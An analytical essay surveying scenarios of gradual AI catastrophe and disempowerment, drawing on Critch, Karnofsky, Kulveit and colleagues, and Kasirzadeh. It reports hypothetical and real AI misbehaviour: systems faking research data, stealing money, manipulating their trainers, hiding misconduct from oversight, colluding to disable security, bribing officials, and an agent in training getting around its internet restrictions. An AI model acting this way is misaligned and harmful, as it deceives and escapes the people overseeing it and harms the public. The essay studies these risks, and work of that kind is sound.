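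A shorter story in the post, "Flash War", applies the idea to human oversight. Two countries each build an AI system to detect attacks. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically. In the other, each country appoints people to watch the system's output, with public instructions to retaliate with full force if it reports an attack. In both versions, a malfunction leads to a war that kills everyone, because both countries rely on deterring threats with threats. Having a person at the controls therefore doesn't guarantee a point where someone makes a decision. The second version assumes that the watchers obey their instructions, though real ones sometimes haven't. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm and reported it as one.

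### Two explanations and what each recommends

Critch thinks that if the production web destroyed humanity, people could explain it in two ways. One is that many agents caused the disaster together, each playing a significant part but none being the main cause. The natural remedy is then to ensure that all the agents, human and artificial, have strong enough preferences against marginalising or killing people. The other is that competitive pressure to produce more led to processes that gradually excluded humans. That suggests reducing the pressure to a tolerable level and introducing more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. Critch compares the two explanations to chemistry and biology, which both describe the human body. He considers both remedies valuable and arguably necessary.

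Under the second explanation, the effective choice lies with the people who set the rules between companies rather than the people inside them. Economists call designing such rules mechanism design. For example, a government could require every large company to have a person approve its biggest contracts. Each company would slow down somewhat, but none would lose business to a domestic rival that skipped the step. The managing director who could not safely refuse the software alone could support such a law at little risk.

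Version 1c shows that companies can escape a national rule by moving to a country without one. The rule would have to bind governments as well, and no existing authority could impose it on them. Critch also concedes that more work is needed on what level of competition is tolerable in any given industry. When a reader asked him for a story in which humanity avoids extinction, he answered that he did not have one. His best guess, which he said was not an optimistic one, was a global framework of regulations or social norms covering the use of computing power.

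### Would an aligned company harm its own shareholders?

Christiano, in the comments on the post, accepted that competition would push companies to automate fully and to produce as efficiently as possible, but he did not see why this would hurt anybody. He argued that an automated company aligned with its shareholders could join the web, make a great deal of money and spend it on what they want, including food and air. He asked at what point such a company would use its resources against them, and why an aligned chief executive would not tell the board where things were heading. Vanessa Kosoy, another AI researcher, likewise thought that the systems in the story were ordinary cases of AI failing its own users.

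In Critch's reply, the automated chief executive at first meets regularly with the board, which corrects it. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them more and more often. The system may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, and Critch mentions antitrust law as one obstacle.

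This is the most specific human decision in Critch's account, and it does not appear in the original story. The board knows what it is giving up, has had a warning, and could bring the meetings back, though the company would then fall behind. Doing so would probably change little unless other boards agreed to do the same, in which case it could change a great deal.

Christiano was not persuaded. He said that a system that keeps its owners content with each decision, while moving further from what they really want, is a central example of misalignment. He and Critch disagree partly about what "alignment" means. Critch treats it as a matter of degree, and he warned against treating numbers close to 1 as if they were 1, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is nowhere near 1 (it is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴). This arithmetic applies to companies only if small losses of alignment compound uncorrected,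 and the board meetings were meant to correct them.

They also disagreed about how much it costs a company to look after people. A company or person who spends part of their income on human welfare reinvests less, so their wealth grows more slowly. Christiano thought the effect was very small. In his example, the average saver reinvests 99% of their income and another reinvests 95%. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the second saver's share of it would have fallen by about half. The loss is smaller in a simple model where wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction reinvested. The second saver's wealth then grows by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, so their share falls by about 31%. On these figures, people could consume a great deal without being competed out of existence.

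Critch agreed that supporting humans would take few resources in the long run, but he expected the early advantage of ignoring them to matter. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A subculture that cares more about efficient business grows up within one of them and makes that culture more productive. The other culture feels threatened and allows a similar subculture of its own. Each step is too small to alarm the leaders into negotiating, and by the time they are alarmed, the subcultures are too powerful to suppress. Christiano asked why people who value only power should outcompete people who value human flourishing and also invest for influence. Critch answered that those who value human flourishing would often find it easiest to copy the other group or invest in it. Christiano still wanted to know what had given that other group its advantage, and the exchange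 ended without agreement.

Shulman objected that a handful of governments have the power to force a slowdown and can coerce the companies under their authority. If their AI advisers were aligned well enough not to lie about an approaching extinction, these governments would learn that their own leaders were going to die too. They are few enough to bargain with each other, and Shulman expected them to treat the danger more like nuclear war than like climate change. He concluded that good alignment between each AI system and its user would basically block Critch's scenarios. His argument depends on governments getting an honest warning while they can still act on it, but in version 1c, by the time they learn the truth, only a civil war would help.

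Rohin Shah, who had also commented on Christiano's first story, thought that the production web required failures of both coordination and alignment. If people prevented either failure, or made it much less severe, he thought the story would no longer be plausible. Critch agreed. Developers could therefore prevent the outcome by building systems that pursue their users' interests, and companies or governments could prevent it by agreeing to limit the race. The two are linked, however, because competition is the main reason anyone would give power to a poorly aligned system.

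### The 2023 version with Stuart Russell

Critch returned to the story in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), written with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. They sort large-scale risks from AI by whose actions lead to them, whether those actors are unified, and whether they mean to cause harm. They place the production web under "diffusion of responsibility", where no one in particular is primarily responsible for creating or using the technology. They cite as a real case the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted in a way that wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People were able to step in afterwards and reverse the damage.

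In the retelling, companies that insist on keeping human workers go out of business because they can't match the prices of automated ones. Life improves in almost every country. The story then reaches an inflection point "that is difficult for the characters in it to perceive". The production web changes from helpful to harmful so gradually that people struggle to act together against it, and the change eventually becomes irreversible.

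Critch and Russell break the process into four steps:

1. AI spreads while it is helping its users.
2. Competition leads institutions to hand over control, because automated firms work faster and prefer to deal with other automated firms.
3. People fail to agree on when to slow down or stop, and by how much.
4. Once the companies can supply one another, they have no economic incentive to protect human well-being.

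The third step is where people have a choice, and slowing down does more harm the later they do it. Early on, it would mean giving up some cheap goods and growth. At the end of the story, people still have to decide when and how to physically stop the machines. In the best case, they succeed and then endure decades of economic dislocation, deprivation and possibly famine. In the worst, they fight a war against the companies or die before they can organise a defence. This ending leaves more room for human action than the 2021 one, in which nobody could stop the companies.

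Critch and Russell propose regulating algorithms as governments regulate food and drugs. Small amounts of lead in food can slowly damage mental health. Consumers cannot detect the lead in any one meal, but food regulators can because they test on everyone's behalf. Similarly, Critch and Russell want one or more institutions to watch how computing systems interact worldwide and assess whether humanity can still shut down or redirect the automated economy. This would make someone responsible for the assessment, but governments would still need to be willing to act on it. Critch and Russell caution that rules adopted in only some places may only determine where harmful algorithms operate.

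### Critch's 2024 forecast and the people who would not object

In October 2024, in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch put the chance that humanity would not survive the development of AI at about 85%, the sum of two separate risks. He gave a 35% chance to losing control of one of the first systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to do any intellectual work that people can. He gave another 50% chance to surviving that stage but then gradually ceding control to AI, through the automation of industries that can sustain a non-human economy. If humanity survived the first risk, it would therefore have about a 77% chance (50 out of 65) of dying out from the second.

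These are Critch's own judgements, not results from a model, and they are much higher than those he gave in 2021. In the comments on the production web post, he put the chance of extinction caused by competing cultures giving up control at 10% or more this century, and the chance of a takeover by a single system at about 3% at most. The two forecasts use slightly different categories, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) tells a later version of the gradual story but gives no probability for it.

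The forecast gives separate dates for the point of no return and the deaths. Critch expected most of the gradual risk, 40 of the 50 percentage points, to arise between 2030 and 2040, and the last people to die between 2040 and 2050. He told a reader that extinction could become inevitable well before it was complete. He also described the 85% as a conditional forecast that he wanted people to change.

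The 2024 account adds a human motive that was missing in 2021. Critch expected between 1% and 10% of people to tolerate an economy without humans, and to gain power from it until they died too. He calls their attitude "successionism", the acceptance of machines as a species that will replace humanity. Some successionists are fixated on short-term goals, some dislike humanity, and some think of AI systems as humanity's children. From conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he guessed that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, were willing to accept human extinction for the sake of other goals. Conversations with one person's colleagues are weak evidence for this estimate. But if he is right about the motive, some steps that look like blind competition are choices by people who know they lead to human extinction.

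Critch and Tsimerman's version also contains more visible choices than the production web. Robots become common in the late 2020s, and people debate whether they deserve moral rights. In more and more places, robots gain the same legal rights as humans. Some countries let AI systems run for office, and others ban people from owning sufficiently intelligent robots. Humans become a minority of both consumers and voters, solar panels cover farmland, and most of the remaining people starve. A legislature or court normally has to decide on changes to voting or property law, often after a public debate, so the people in this story could recognise the choices they faced, even if they misjudged the consequences.

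Critch's remedy is for countries to coordinate permanently in favour of industries that serve humans rather than machines, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment. Companies in these industries would profit from keeping people alive and would lobby for laws that did so. He co-founded a healthcare company partly for this reason. Readers of *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* doubted that the remedy would work. One asked how people could keep such laws in place without economic, political or military power. Critch replied that they couldn't, so humans must keep some of that power. He said that patients still have some because they are the healthcare industry's final customers. Another reader pointed out that people who strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power. If so, political will is less of an obstacle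 than getting people to agree that they are heading for extinction and to agree on policies that would prevent it.

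## Karnofsky's account: the same argument for caution, lost many times

Karnofsky (2023), in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, imagines people arguing openly about the danger of AI, and the side that wants caution loses again and again. Critch's managers mostly gave way to competition, whereas in Karnofsky's story somebody with authority hears the case for slowing down and rejects it.

The story is Karnofsky's default picture of what happens if people do little to prepare for misaligned AI. He wrote it to help readers visualise the danger, not to prove that it exists. The story assumes that AI able to automate scientific research arrives soon, in a world otherwise much like today's.

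### Fixes that work as far as anyone can tell

The first products do jobs such as customer service. They sometimes give false information, tell customers how to do something illegal, or say something offensive. Companies create situations that might provoke such answers, then penalise those answers in training and reward better ones. If they penalise too heavily, the products refuse to answer ordinary questions. Overall the problems become much rarer, and some people conclude that the market takes care of safety because nobody can sell an unsafe product.

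Later, AI systems become about as useful to a research team as a top human scientist. They design better algorithms and chips and also help with safety research, which gets far less attention and money. Companies begin to give them open-ended instructions, such as designing a car that outsells the current ones, and reward whatever gets results. The failures become more serious. One system fakes data to make its new algorithm look like an improvement, and engineers use the algorithm for some time before they find out. Another, told to make money, breaks into other people's bank accounts. Others manipulate the people training them into giving good ratings or running more copies.

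The companies respond as they did before, and recorded incidents fall again. As in Christiano's example of the disabled server, such corrections might only teach a system to avoid getting caught. Karnofsky describes how they could also teach it to plan further ahead. If people discover a theft months afterwards and penalise the system for it, the system can no longer aim only for good feedback at the end of each day. It has to consider whether anyone will ever punish what it is doing now. The safest way for it to steal would be one that nobody could reverse, and if it defeated humanity, it would never face a penalty again.

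Karnofsky compares the problem to the case of the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times while officials disqualified many of his competitors for doping. More than five years after his last win, investigators concluded that he had used drugs throughout his career. A system might also behave well while people have power over it and change once they don't, like King Lear's daughters, and nobody can reliably test for this in advance.

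Companies do respond to failures in roughly this way. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model the company had trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests and improve its alignment methods. This episode matches the middle of Karnofsky's story, but it doesn't show whether such a model learns to behave well or to avoid detection.

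### The argument between A and B

Karnofsky then gives a conversation between two people at a leading AI company. A, who pitches the company to investors, is pleased that it can soon build a model ten times as big as the state of the art. B is worried about licensing such a model to military and financial customers, and makes four requests:

1. Hold back the next model until the company can show that the risk is low. A answers that safety training has been very successful, and that a less cautious company would go ahead anyway.
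2. Ask the government to regulate all AI companies. A answers that other countries would catch up with the United States, and that competitors would race ahead while the company was lobbying.
3. Tighten security so that a foreign spy cannot steal the model. A answers that security is already intense, and that moving to a bunker or to servers cut off from the internet would take too much time.
4. Give safety research a larger share of the budget and staff. A refuses because the company has to stay ahead, an answer B has predicted.

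The requests become more modest, but A's answer hardly changes. The first request would stop the company's main work, while the last would only move some money and people. Although competition is a serious reason not to stop alone, it is a poor reason to neglect security, because a state that steals the model catches up immediately, which is what A fears. Someone else in A's position could have granted the last two requests without giving up the race.

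They also disagree about who has to prove what. A has a chart on which worrying incidents become rarer as models become more powerful, and expects a big enough model to have essentially none. B replies that the systems may be getting better at hiding bad behaviour. The company's own specialists spent about a week analysing a system that had stolen money, and they could not explain why it did so. When A asks for evidence that the systems are hiding anything, B answers that A should be producing evidence of safety, since the company is imposing the risk on the whole world.

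The chart cannot settle this, because both explanations predict it. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the systems are hiding their misbehaviour. She puts the probability that recorded incidents would fall at 95% if the systems are safe and 90% if they are hiding it. After seeing the chart, she should still think there is about a 19% chance that they are hiding it (0.18 ÷ 0.94). When the evidence is this weak, the decision depends on who must prove their case. The company builds the model if B must prove danger, and waits if A must prove safety.

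### Many decisions with the same result

Karnofsky writes that "many versions of the above debate happen, at many different stages" and in many places. Most of them would qualify as decision points, at least within one company. A has the authority to decide, and B has stated the question almost as clearly as anyone could. A calls the alternatives expensive, difficult and speculative, but not impossible. A's answer determines whether the company builds the model. It has less effect on the world, because people at other companies are having the same argument.

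Suppose five companies each hold the debate once, and B has an even chance of winning at each. The chance that all five hold back is 1 in 32, or about 3%. This calculation assumes the debates are independent, but they aren't, because A gives much the same reasons in each. Anything that weakened those reasons, such as a cheap safety measure or a standard that bound every competitor, would help B at all five companies at once.

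People in Karnofsky's story decide to train the next model or sell it to another customer, but nobody decides to hand civilisation to AI. Eventually AI systems, many of them built by other AI systems, run fleets of drones, manage large companies' finances and help politicians to propose laws.

In 2026 B's side won the argument a few times, including when OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. For that run, it accepted B's rule about the burden of proof. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security standards. In September it paused again after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot,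 according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

A's answer is therefore not inevitable, even at a company with strong competitors. But OpenAI was reacting to incidents that had already happened, and it only delayed its work. When it slowed work on its Astra model in August, it said it would eventually release the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

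### Why strong warnings may not be enough

In the later part of the story, the evidence for B's side becomes much stronger. Researchers get better at what Karnofsky calls digital neuroscience, the study of what is going on inside an AI system. When they examine a system at random, it often appears to be seeking as much power as it can get without people detecting it. There are also alarming events:

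- An AI steals a huge sum from a bank after the bank's own AI systems disable the security, apparently by arrangement.
- A new party devoted to the rights of AIs takes over a small country, and many people suspect that AI systems have manipulated or bribed its members.
- Some companies build ever more servers and robot-run factories, and nobody is sure what they are for.

Many people now demand an immediate halt, but others dispute the readings. Some say the methods are unreliable. Others point out that humans also want power and think about what they can get away with, yet most would not take over the world. Other researchers publish studies claiming to show that the systems are safe. These researchers may want development to continue, may be careless, or may have taken bribes from AI systems. People who accept that the incidents happened can still call them anomalies and insist that their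 country must stay ahead.

Speed makes these disputes harder to resolve. Suppose investigators take six months to explain the bank theft, while companies release a better model every three. The findings then describe a system two generations old, and anyone who wants to continue can say that the current one is different. Meanwhile, AI has taken over more of the economy, so a halt would do more economic damage than before the theft. Karnofsky says that by this stage "it's just too late", so the point of no return comes before the loudest calls for a halt. In his account, AI systems go on to run whole companies and countries, by force or through people they have bribed or threatened, and humans either die out or live under AI control.

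It is hard to believe that governments would treat the loss of a country as an anomaly, and Karnofsky assumes this more than he argues for it. The dispute over evidence is easier to believe, and he later faced a milder version of it at Anthropic, where he led the rewrite of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that the company activated stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed a low risk of helping novices make chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after considerable work that included a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

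He calls this gap the "grey zone" and expects AI companies to stay in it for a long time. There, B can show that A has no proof of safety and still have nothing that would convince a government. Karnofsky thinks a company that paused alone while in this zone would mostly look as if it were "crying wolf", though he accepts that such a pause could be right in future.

Committing to a pause in advance caused a different problem. The old policy implied that Anthropic would stop if its models crossed certain thresholds, and Karnofsky felt enormous pressure on the company to conclude that they had not. The new version drops the implied commitment, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, lists this pressure among the company's reasons. One critic, commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, doubted that Karnofsky had been consistent, since he had earlier written a report on "if-then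 commitments". On pausing alone, Karnofsky is now closer to A than to B, but he still wants the regulation that A refused to ask for.

### Would hard limits and the law catch these failures?

A reader of the 2023 scenario objected in the comments that ordinary engineering would prevent most of its failures. One program could propose an algorithm while another tested it and put the real results into the report, leaving no opportunity to fake data. A trading system could predict prices and pass its recommendations to a separate program that placed legal orders, and nobody would have reason to give it hacking skills. If money disappeared anyway, the victim would call the police, and the company that deployed the system might be liable.

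Karnofsky saw some hope in such measures but expected people to abandon them. Separating planning from execution is slower and more complicated than giving an AI a goal and access to a computer. The extra work is worthwhile while systems are unreliable. As they improve, each check a company removes seems to speed up the work, and the company never sees a downside. He added that events could unfold in a few years, while good regulation for a new problem often takes much longer.

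The reader then asked for an example of a task where everyone would miss the harm for months. Karnofsky mentioned programmers who cut corners and officials who secretly plot a coup. The reader accepted that training could produce the first kind of failure, but thought the second required an AI to plan ahead and understand its overseers, abilities that developers would have to build in deliberately. Karnofsky expected those abilities to come with more ambitious tasks, and most of the disagreement depends on whether he is right.

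The events of 2026 support Karnofsky on engineering, since companies did build general-purpose agents that could attack other companies' systems. The reader's point about victims is stronger, because a bank or a hacked company has a strong reason to investigate. Liability gives less protection against a company that deceives itself with faked research results, or against factories that harm nobody until there are too many to stop.

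### *Success without dignity*

Karnofsky did not think that losing these arguments made disaster certain. In *Success without dignity* (2023), he put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at more than 10% even if the field working on the problem hardly grew and had no surprising insights. "Dignity" in the title means a serious and competent effort. He was disagreeing with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a far more pessimistic AI safety researcher.

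In the hopeful version, AI at roughly human level may turn out to be easy to align. Companies could train AI "watchdogs" to argue that other systems are dangerous, and have people check a random sample of the arguments in depth. They could also search hard for situations in which their systems behave badly, if only to avoid lawsuits. If these measures worked, safe systems would greatly outnumber dangerous ones and could take over much of the safety research. They might find a cheap method of alignment that everyone adopts, or demonstrate the danger convincingly enough to persuade policymakers.

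In the stumbling scenario, people dispute what every demonstration shows, so none is decisive. In the hopeful version, trustworthy AI systems gather the evidence and help make the case. Whether such systems exist depends partly on how hard alignment is, which neither A nor B can choose. One condition has also become less favourable since 2023. Karnofsky took comfort that the best models had received only "tiny amounts" of reinforcement learning, though he guessed that this would change. Phan and colleagues now credit reinforcement learning with rapid advances in AI reasoning.

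He expected society's handling of AI to look like a "dumpster fire" even if it succeeded, as he thought most successful human ventures do up close. Flawed efforts can still work, just as a bed net with large holes can still prevent malaria. On this view, B's smaller requests are worth making even after the larger ones fail, because a somewhat bigger safety budget or somewhat better security could decide the outcome if alignment turns out to be fairly easy.

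A reader of *Success without dignity* agreed that the burden of proof lay with people who predict doom, but doubted that good luck was a strong default assumption. The reader argued that people who introduce revolutionary technologies have almost never shown much foresight about the long-term effects, citing social media and the food industry's part in the obesity epidemic. A good outcome would then require people to become much better at steering technology. The reader conceded that such general comparisons settle little, and that the difficulty of alignment and the speed of AI progress matter far more.

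## Gradual disempowerment: institutions that stop needing people

In Karnofsky's story, an AI company has some reason to listen to employees like B because it still needs people to build its models. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers what happens when companies, governments and cultures can manage without people. It argues that institutions have served people partly because they needed them, so people could lose control as AI removes that need, even if no AI system seeks power or disobeys its owner.

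### The argument in six steps

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for how far any system gives people what they want, whether it is an AI model or an economy. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People take part in large systems, such as economies and governments, that shape the future. These systems broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. Two things keep them that way. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting and buying, and the systems need human work and thought to function.
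3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one can make the others worse. A company can turn money into political influence, for example, and use the influence to make more money.
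6. If the systems drift together, people end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps eventually unable to feed themselves.

People control institutions explicitly when they vote, boycott or strike. They also exercise implicit control without intending to. A government that wants skilled workers pays for schools, and one that relies on conscripts can't treat their families too badly. Kulveit and colleagues call this "implicit alignment", and they think people overlook it because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

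| | Explicit control | Implicit control | How AI could weaken both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Buying, boycotting, striking | Companies need workers, and customers with wages to spend | AI does the work, so wages dry up |
| State | Voting, protesting, going to court | Governments need taxpayers, officials, police and soldiers | AI profits supply the taxes, and machines run the offices and patrols |
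| Culture | Teaching, criticising, moderating | Ideas survive only if living people pass them on | AI systems create and spread ideas themselves |

The role of culture is the least obvious. An ideology that ruined its followers has usually died out with them, which has limited the harm it could do. That limit disappears if AI systems can keep such an ideology going.

In the economy, the two kinds of control are closely connected because people buy things with the wages they earn. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex work. AI could take over the complex work too, and by default money would then stop flowing to workers. These figures measure how much the present economy depends on people,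 but not how badly people would fare if it stopped depending on them.

### A state that lives on AI profits

In a hypothetical country, the government collects 100 billion a year, 80 billion of it from taxes on people's wages and purchases. The finance minister could save 5 billion a year by cutting school funding, but workers would be less educated and would eventually pay 10% less tax, a loss of 8 billion a year. Even a minister who doesn't care about children would therefore keep funding the schools.

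Now suppose AI systems do most of the work. The government still collects 100 billion, but only 10 billion comes from people and the rest from taxes on AI profits. The same cut still saves 5 billion but now loses only 1 billion in tax revenue. A minister who cares about children can keep the schools, but one who doesn't no longer has a financial reason to keep them.

Voters could still remove that minister, but the loss of implicit control also weakens the vote. Suppose the government loses an election and refuses to leave. Today, officials can ignore its orders, workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to clear the streets. Governments respect election results partly because so many people could otherwise make governing impossible. In the AI-funded state, taxes keep arriving and automated offices keep running during a general strike. Kulveit and colleagues expect that such a state might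 also predict unrest and shut it down before it puts pressure on the government.

The closest existing example is what political scientists call a "rentier state", which is funded mainly by income such as oil revenue. A government that doesn't tax its citizens has less need to bargain with them, and it can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, makes the same comparison, citing Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman.

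The comparison with oil states could understate or overstate the risk. An oil state still needs human police and soldiers, who can refuse an order or join a coup, so a state with automated forces would depend on people even less. But oil doesn't always weaken democracy. Norway, already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, has remained one and still taxes its residents heavily. Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states as an illustration and don't measure how strong the effect is.

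Norway's example suggests that the order of events matters, and the case for a token tax in *Position* depends on the same idea. (Tokens are the small units of text that AI models process.) Governments would have to pass the tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. This would be a decision point with a deadline, because a legislature could recognise the question and act on it, although this would make AI more expensive. The tax would also make the government more dependent on AI for its income, and it would protect citizens only if they also kept control of how the money is spent.

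### Richer but less powerful

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live better than ever while their share of influence shrinks. Suppose people account for 70 of the 100 units spent in today's economy. If the economy grows to 10,000 units and their share falls to 2%, they spend 200 units, almost three times as much as before. But companies then earn 98% of their income elsewhere and have little reason to consider what people want.

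In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. AI-run companies also want land, energy and raw materials, and they may be able to pay more for them. If that competition made food and housing ten times as expensive, the people in the example could afford less than a third as much of both as they used to, though entertainment might still be almost free. Relative disempowerment can therefore turn into absolute disempowerment without anyone taking anything by force.

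Some people doubt that the relative kind would be a catastrophe. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's 2025 forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggested that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could even be good from an impartial point of view. He pointed out that the aristocracy lost influence in the Industrial Revolution and few people regret it. Kulveit and colleagues would count even a comfortable decline as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources to its own ends. The disagreement is partly about values, but the two cases also differ. The aristocrats lost power to other people, who needed the same food and air, and their descendants could take up the new occupations. Neither would be true of people who lost power to machines.

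### Redistribution and the shifted burden

If people lose their wages to AI, the state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens may then lose leverage over the state, because they would live on its payments instead of funding it with their taxes. The state would also gain leverage over them. The payments would solve the economic problem only as long as the government was willing to make them, and it could, for example, stop paying people who protest.

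Other remedies can backfire in similar ways. A government that protects people from harmful AI-made culture has to decide what they may see and say, which makes the government harder to hold to account. Giving voters more direct power over the state makes it more vulnerable if AI systems shape what voters believe. Kulveit, speaking only for himself in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, compares many conversations on the subject to a shell game. People say the state will fix the economy, then that culture will fix the state, and then that the economy or the state will fix culture. Each answer is reasonable alone, but all three are coming to need people less at the same time.

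The argument shows only that shifting the burden can fail. Pensioners in many democracies live largely on state payments, and politicians are still afraid to cut those payments. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that those states still depend on workers, most of whom expect to be pensioners one day. Nobody knows how long pensioners would keep their influence in a country where no one worked.

Legislators could still design the payments well or badly. A monthly grant that a minister can suspend gives the state far more power over citizens than shares in AI companies that citizens own outright. Citizens with shares would still depend on the courts to enforce their property rights, but taking the shares away would require more than one minister's decision.

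### Would owners and leaders keep their power?

People who lose their wages may still have other income. The critique *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that people will still own the capital, so if AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to human owners. If AI systems do earn wages, competition between easily copied systems may push those wages down to running costs, and governments could tax anything above that. The critique accepts that only a small fraction of people own much capital, so the likely result on this view is an extreme concentration of wealth among humans, some of whom would remain very powerful.

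Millidge, in an essay that Kulveit and colleagues cite, replies with the example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs because owning the old sources of wealth didn't give it the new ones. The critic's answer is that AI could invest on the owners' behalf. The English example also shows one group of people losing to another. For machines to end up with the wealth, either the law must let them own property or they must spend their owners' money against the owners' interests. In the *Gradual disempowerment* comment thread on the forum LessWrong, one of the paper's co-authors expected AI rights to be the most important point, and the first where existing protections would start to break down. If so, giving AI systems property rights would be a major decision, which legislatures or courts would have to make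 openly.

The critic's political objection resembles the one Shulman made to Critch. Truthful AI advisers would warn the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies that they were about to lose power, and so small a group could negotiate. The critic guessed that if developers solve alignment, the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Ryan, a commenter in the LessWrong thread, made a similar case. The replies in the thread raise several difficulties:

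- **Coordination may be too expensive.** A co-author accepted that the paper had not directly addressed the objection. If leaders can cheaply agree to stop a race, things may go well, but if agreement is expensive, they "might walk into a trap with eyes wide open".
- **Asking for advice takes time.** Once AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, an organisation that gives its human leaders days to think will lose to one that doesn't. Ryan answered that owners could let AI make all the decisions, as long as they still chose how to spend the profits.
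- **The adviser may serve an institution.** Kulveit argues that the most capable systems will probably come from companies and governments, which weaker AI will already have changed. One reply imagined an adviser that confirms the danger, recommends massive reform of the government, and then refuses to help because its overseers are loyal to that government.
- **Some people won't want the advice.** Suppose half of the relevant officials ask their AI systems how to stop a dangerous race, while the other half ask how to follow the rules and avoid embarrassment. The race may well continue.

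Ryan also thought keeping people alive would be cheap, because feeding everyone costs about 1% of world GDP today and would cost a smaller share of a much larger economy. Another commenter replied that feeding people is a minimal standard, and that an investor would still prefer a company that spent nothing on them.

The critic and Ryan make the stronger case on whether *all* humans would lose power, because the paper never explains in detail how a well-informed president or majority shareholder would lose it. Their objection is much less reassuring for everyone else. If a few owners and officials keep control, most people have no part in the decision points that remain, and they have lost the implicit control that once gave leaders a reason to consider their interests.

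### What people could still decide

Formal authority could persist after effective influence has gone, as Sienicki and Sienicki note. A bill in the British Parliament still needs the monarch's assent to become law, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. In the disempowered future, elections could become a similar formality. Voters would have a clear question and several candidates, so three of the four conditions for a decision point would hold, but the outcome would no longer depend on their answer. A shopper could still choose between two brands of coffee, but her choice would hardly affect what the economy produces.

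The choices that count therefore come while institutions still need people. Legislators can decide who may own property, and ministers can decide whether human soldiers remain necessary. Company boards can keep people in charge of large decisions. Each of these choices gives up some growth or military strength, and the price rises as competitors automate. Kulveit and colleagues expect that those who resist the pressure will eventually lose their place to those who don't. (*Why do we need social singularity?* observes that gradual accounts share an assumption of uninterrupted technological progress in AI.)

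Kulveit and colleagues write in their summary that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, but in their conclusion they say that people can currently intervene. Both can be true because slowing the process is a different goal from stopping it. People can slow it now, for example by requiring human oversight or taxing AI revenue. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to serve mostly as "stopgaps", because the more value a rule sacrifices, the more companies gain by evading it, and because countries that adopt such rules may fall behind countries that don't. No one has yet described a society in which very capable AI does most of the work and people permanently keep their influence. Intervening now gives people time to look for a way to achieve this, but if no one finds one, it will only delay the loss of influence.

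*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* instead concludes from the slow pace that most of the work can wait, because people can learn as the problem develops and will have better AI to help them. Waiting is sensible if the problem leaves people's ability to respond intact, but Kulveit and colleagues think disempowerment may weaken the means of correcting course. A legislature that waited for clear evidence would know more when it acted, but it might have less power to enforce its decisions.

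### Kasirzadeh's triggering event

In Kulveit's account, institutions may keep working smoothly without people. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, instead describes a gradual process that ends with institutions breaking down. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". Kasirzadeh contrasts this with a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system.

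Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Companies have resisted the taxes needed for a universal basic income. Fake media have made rational public debate almost impossible, surveillance has spread through democracies, and criminals can take over household devices and use them to attack infrastructure. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash the markets and set off riots. Countries that no longer trust each other fail to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

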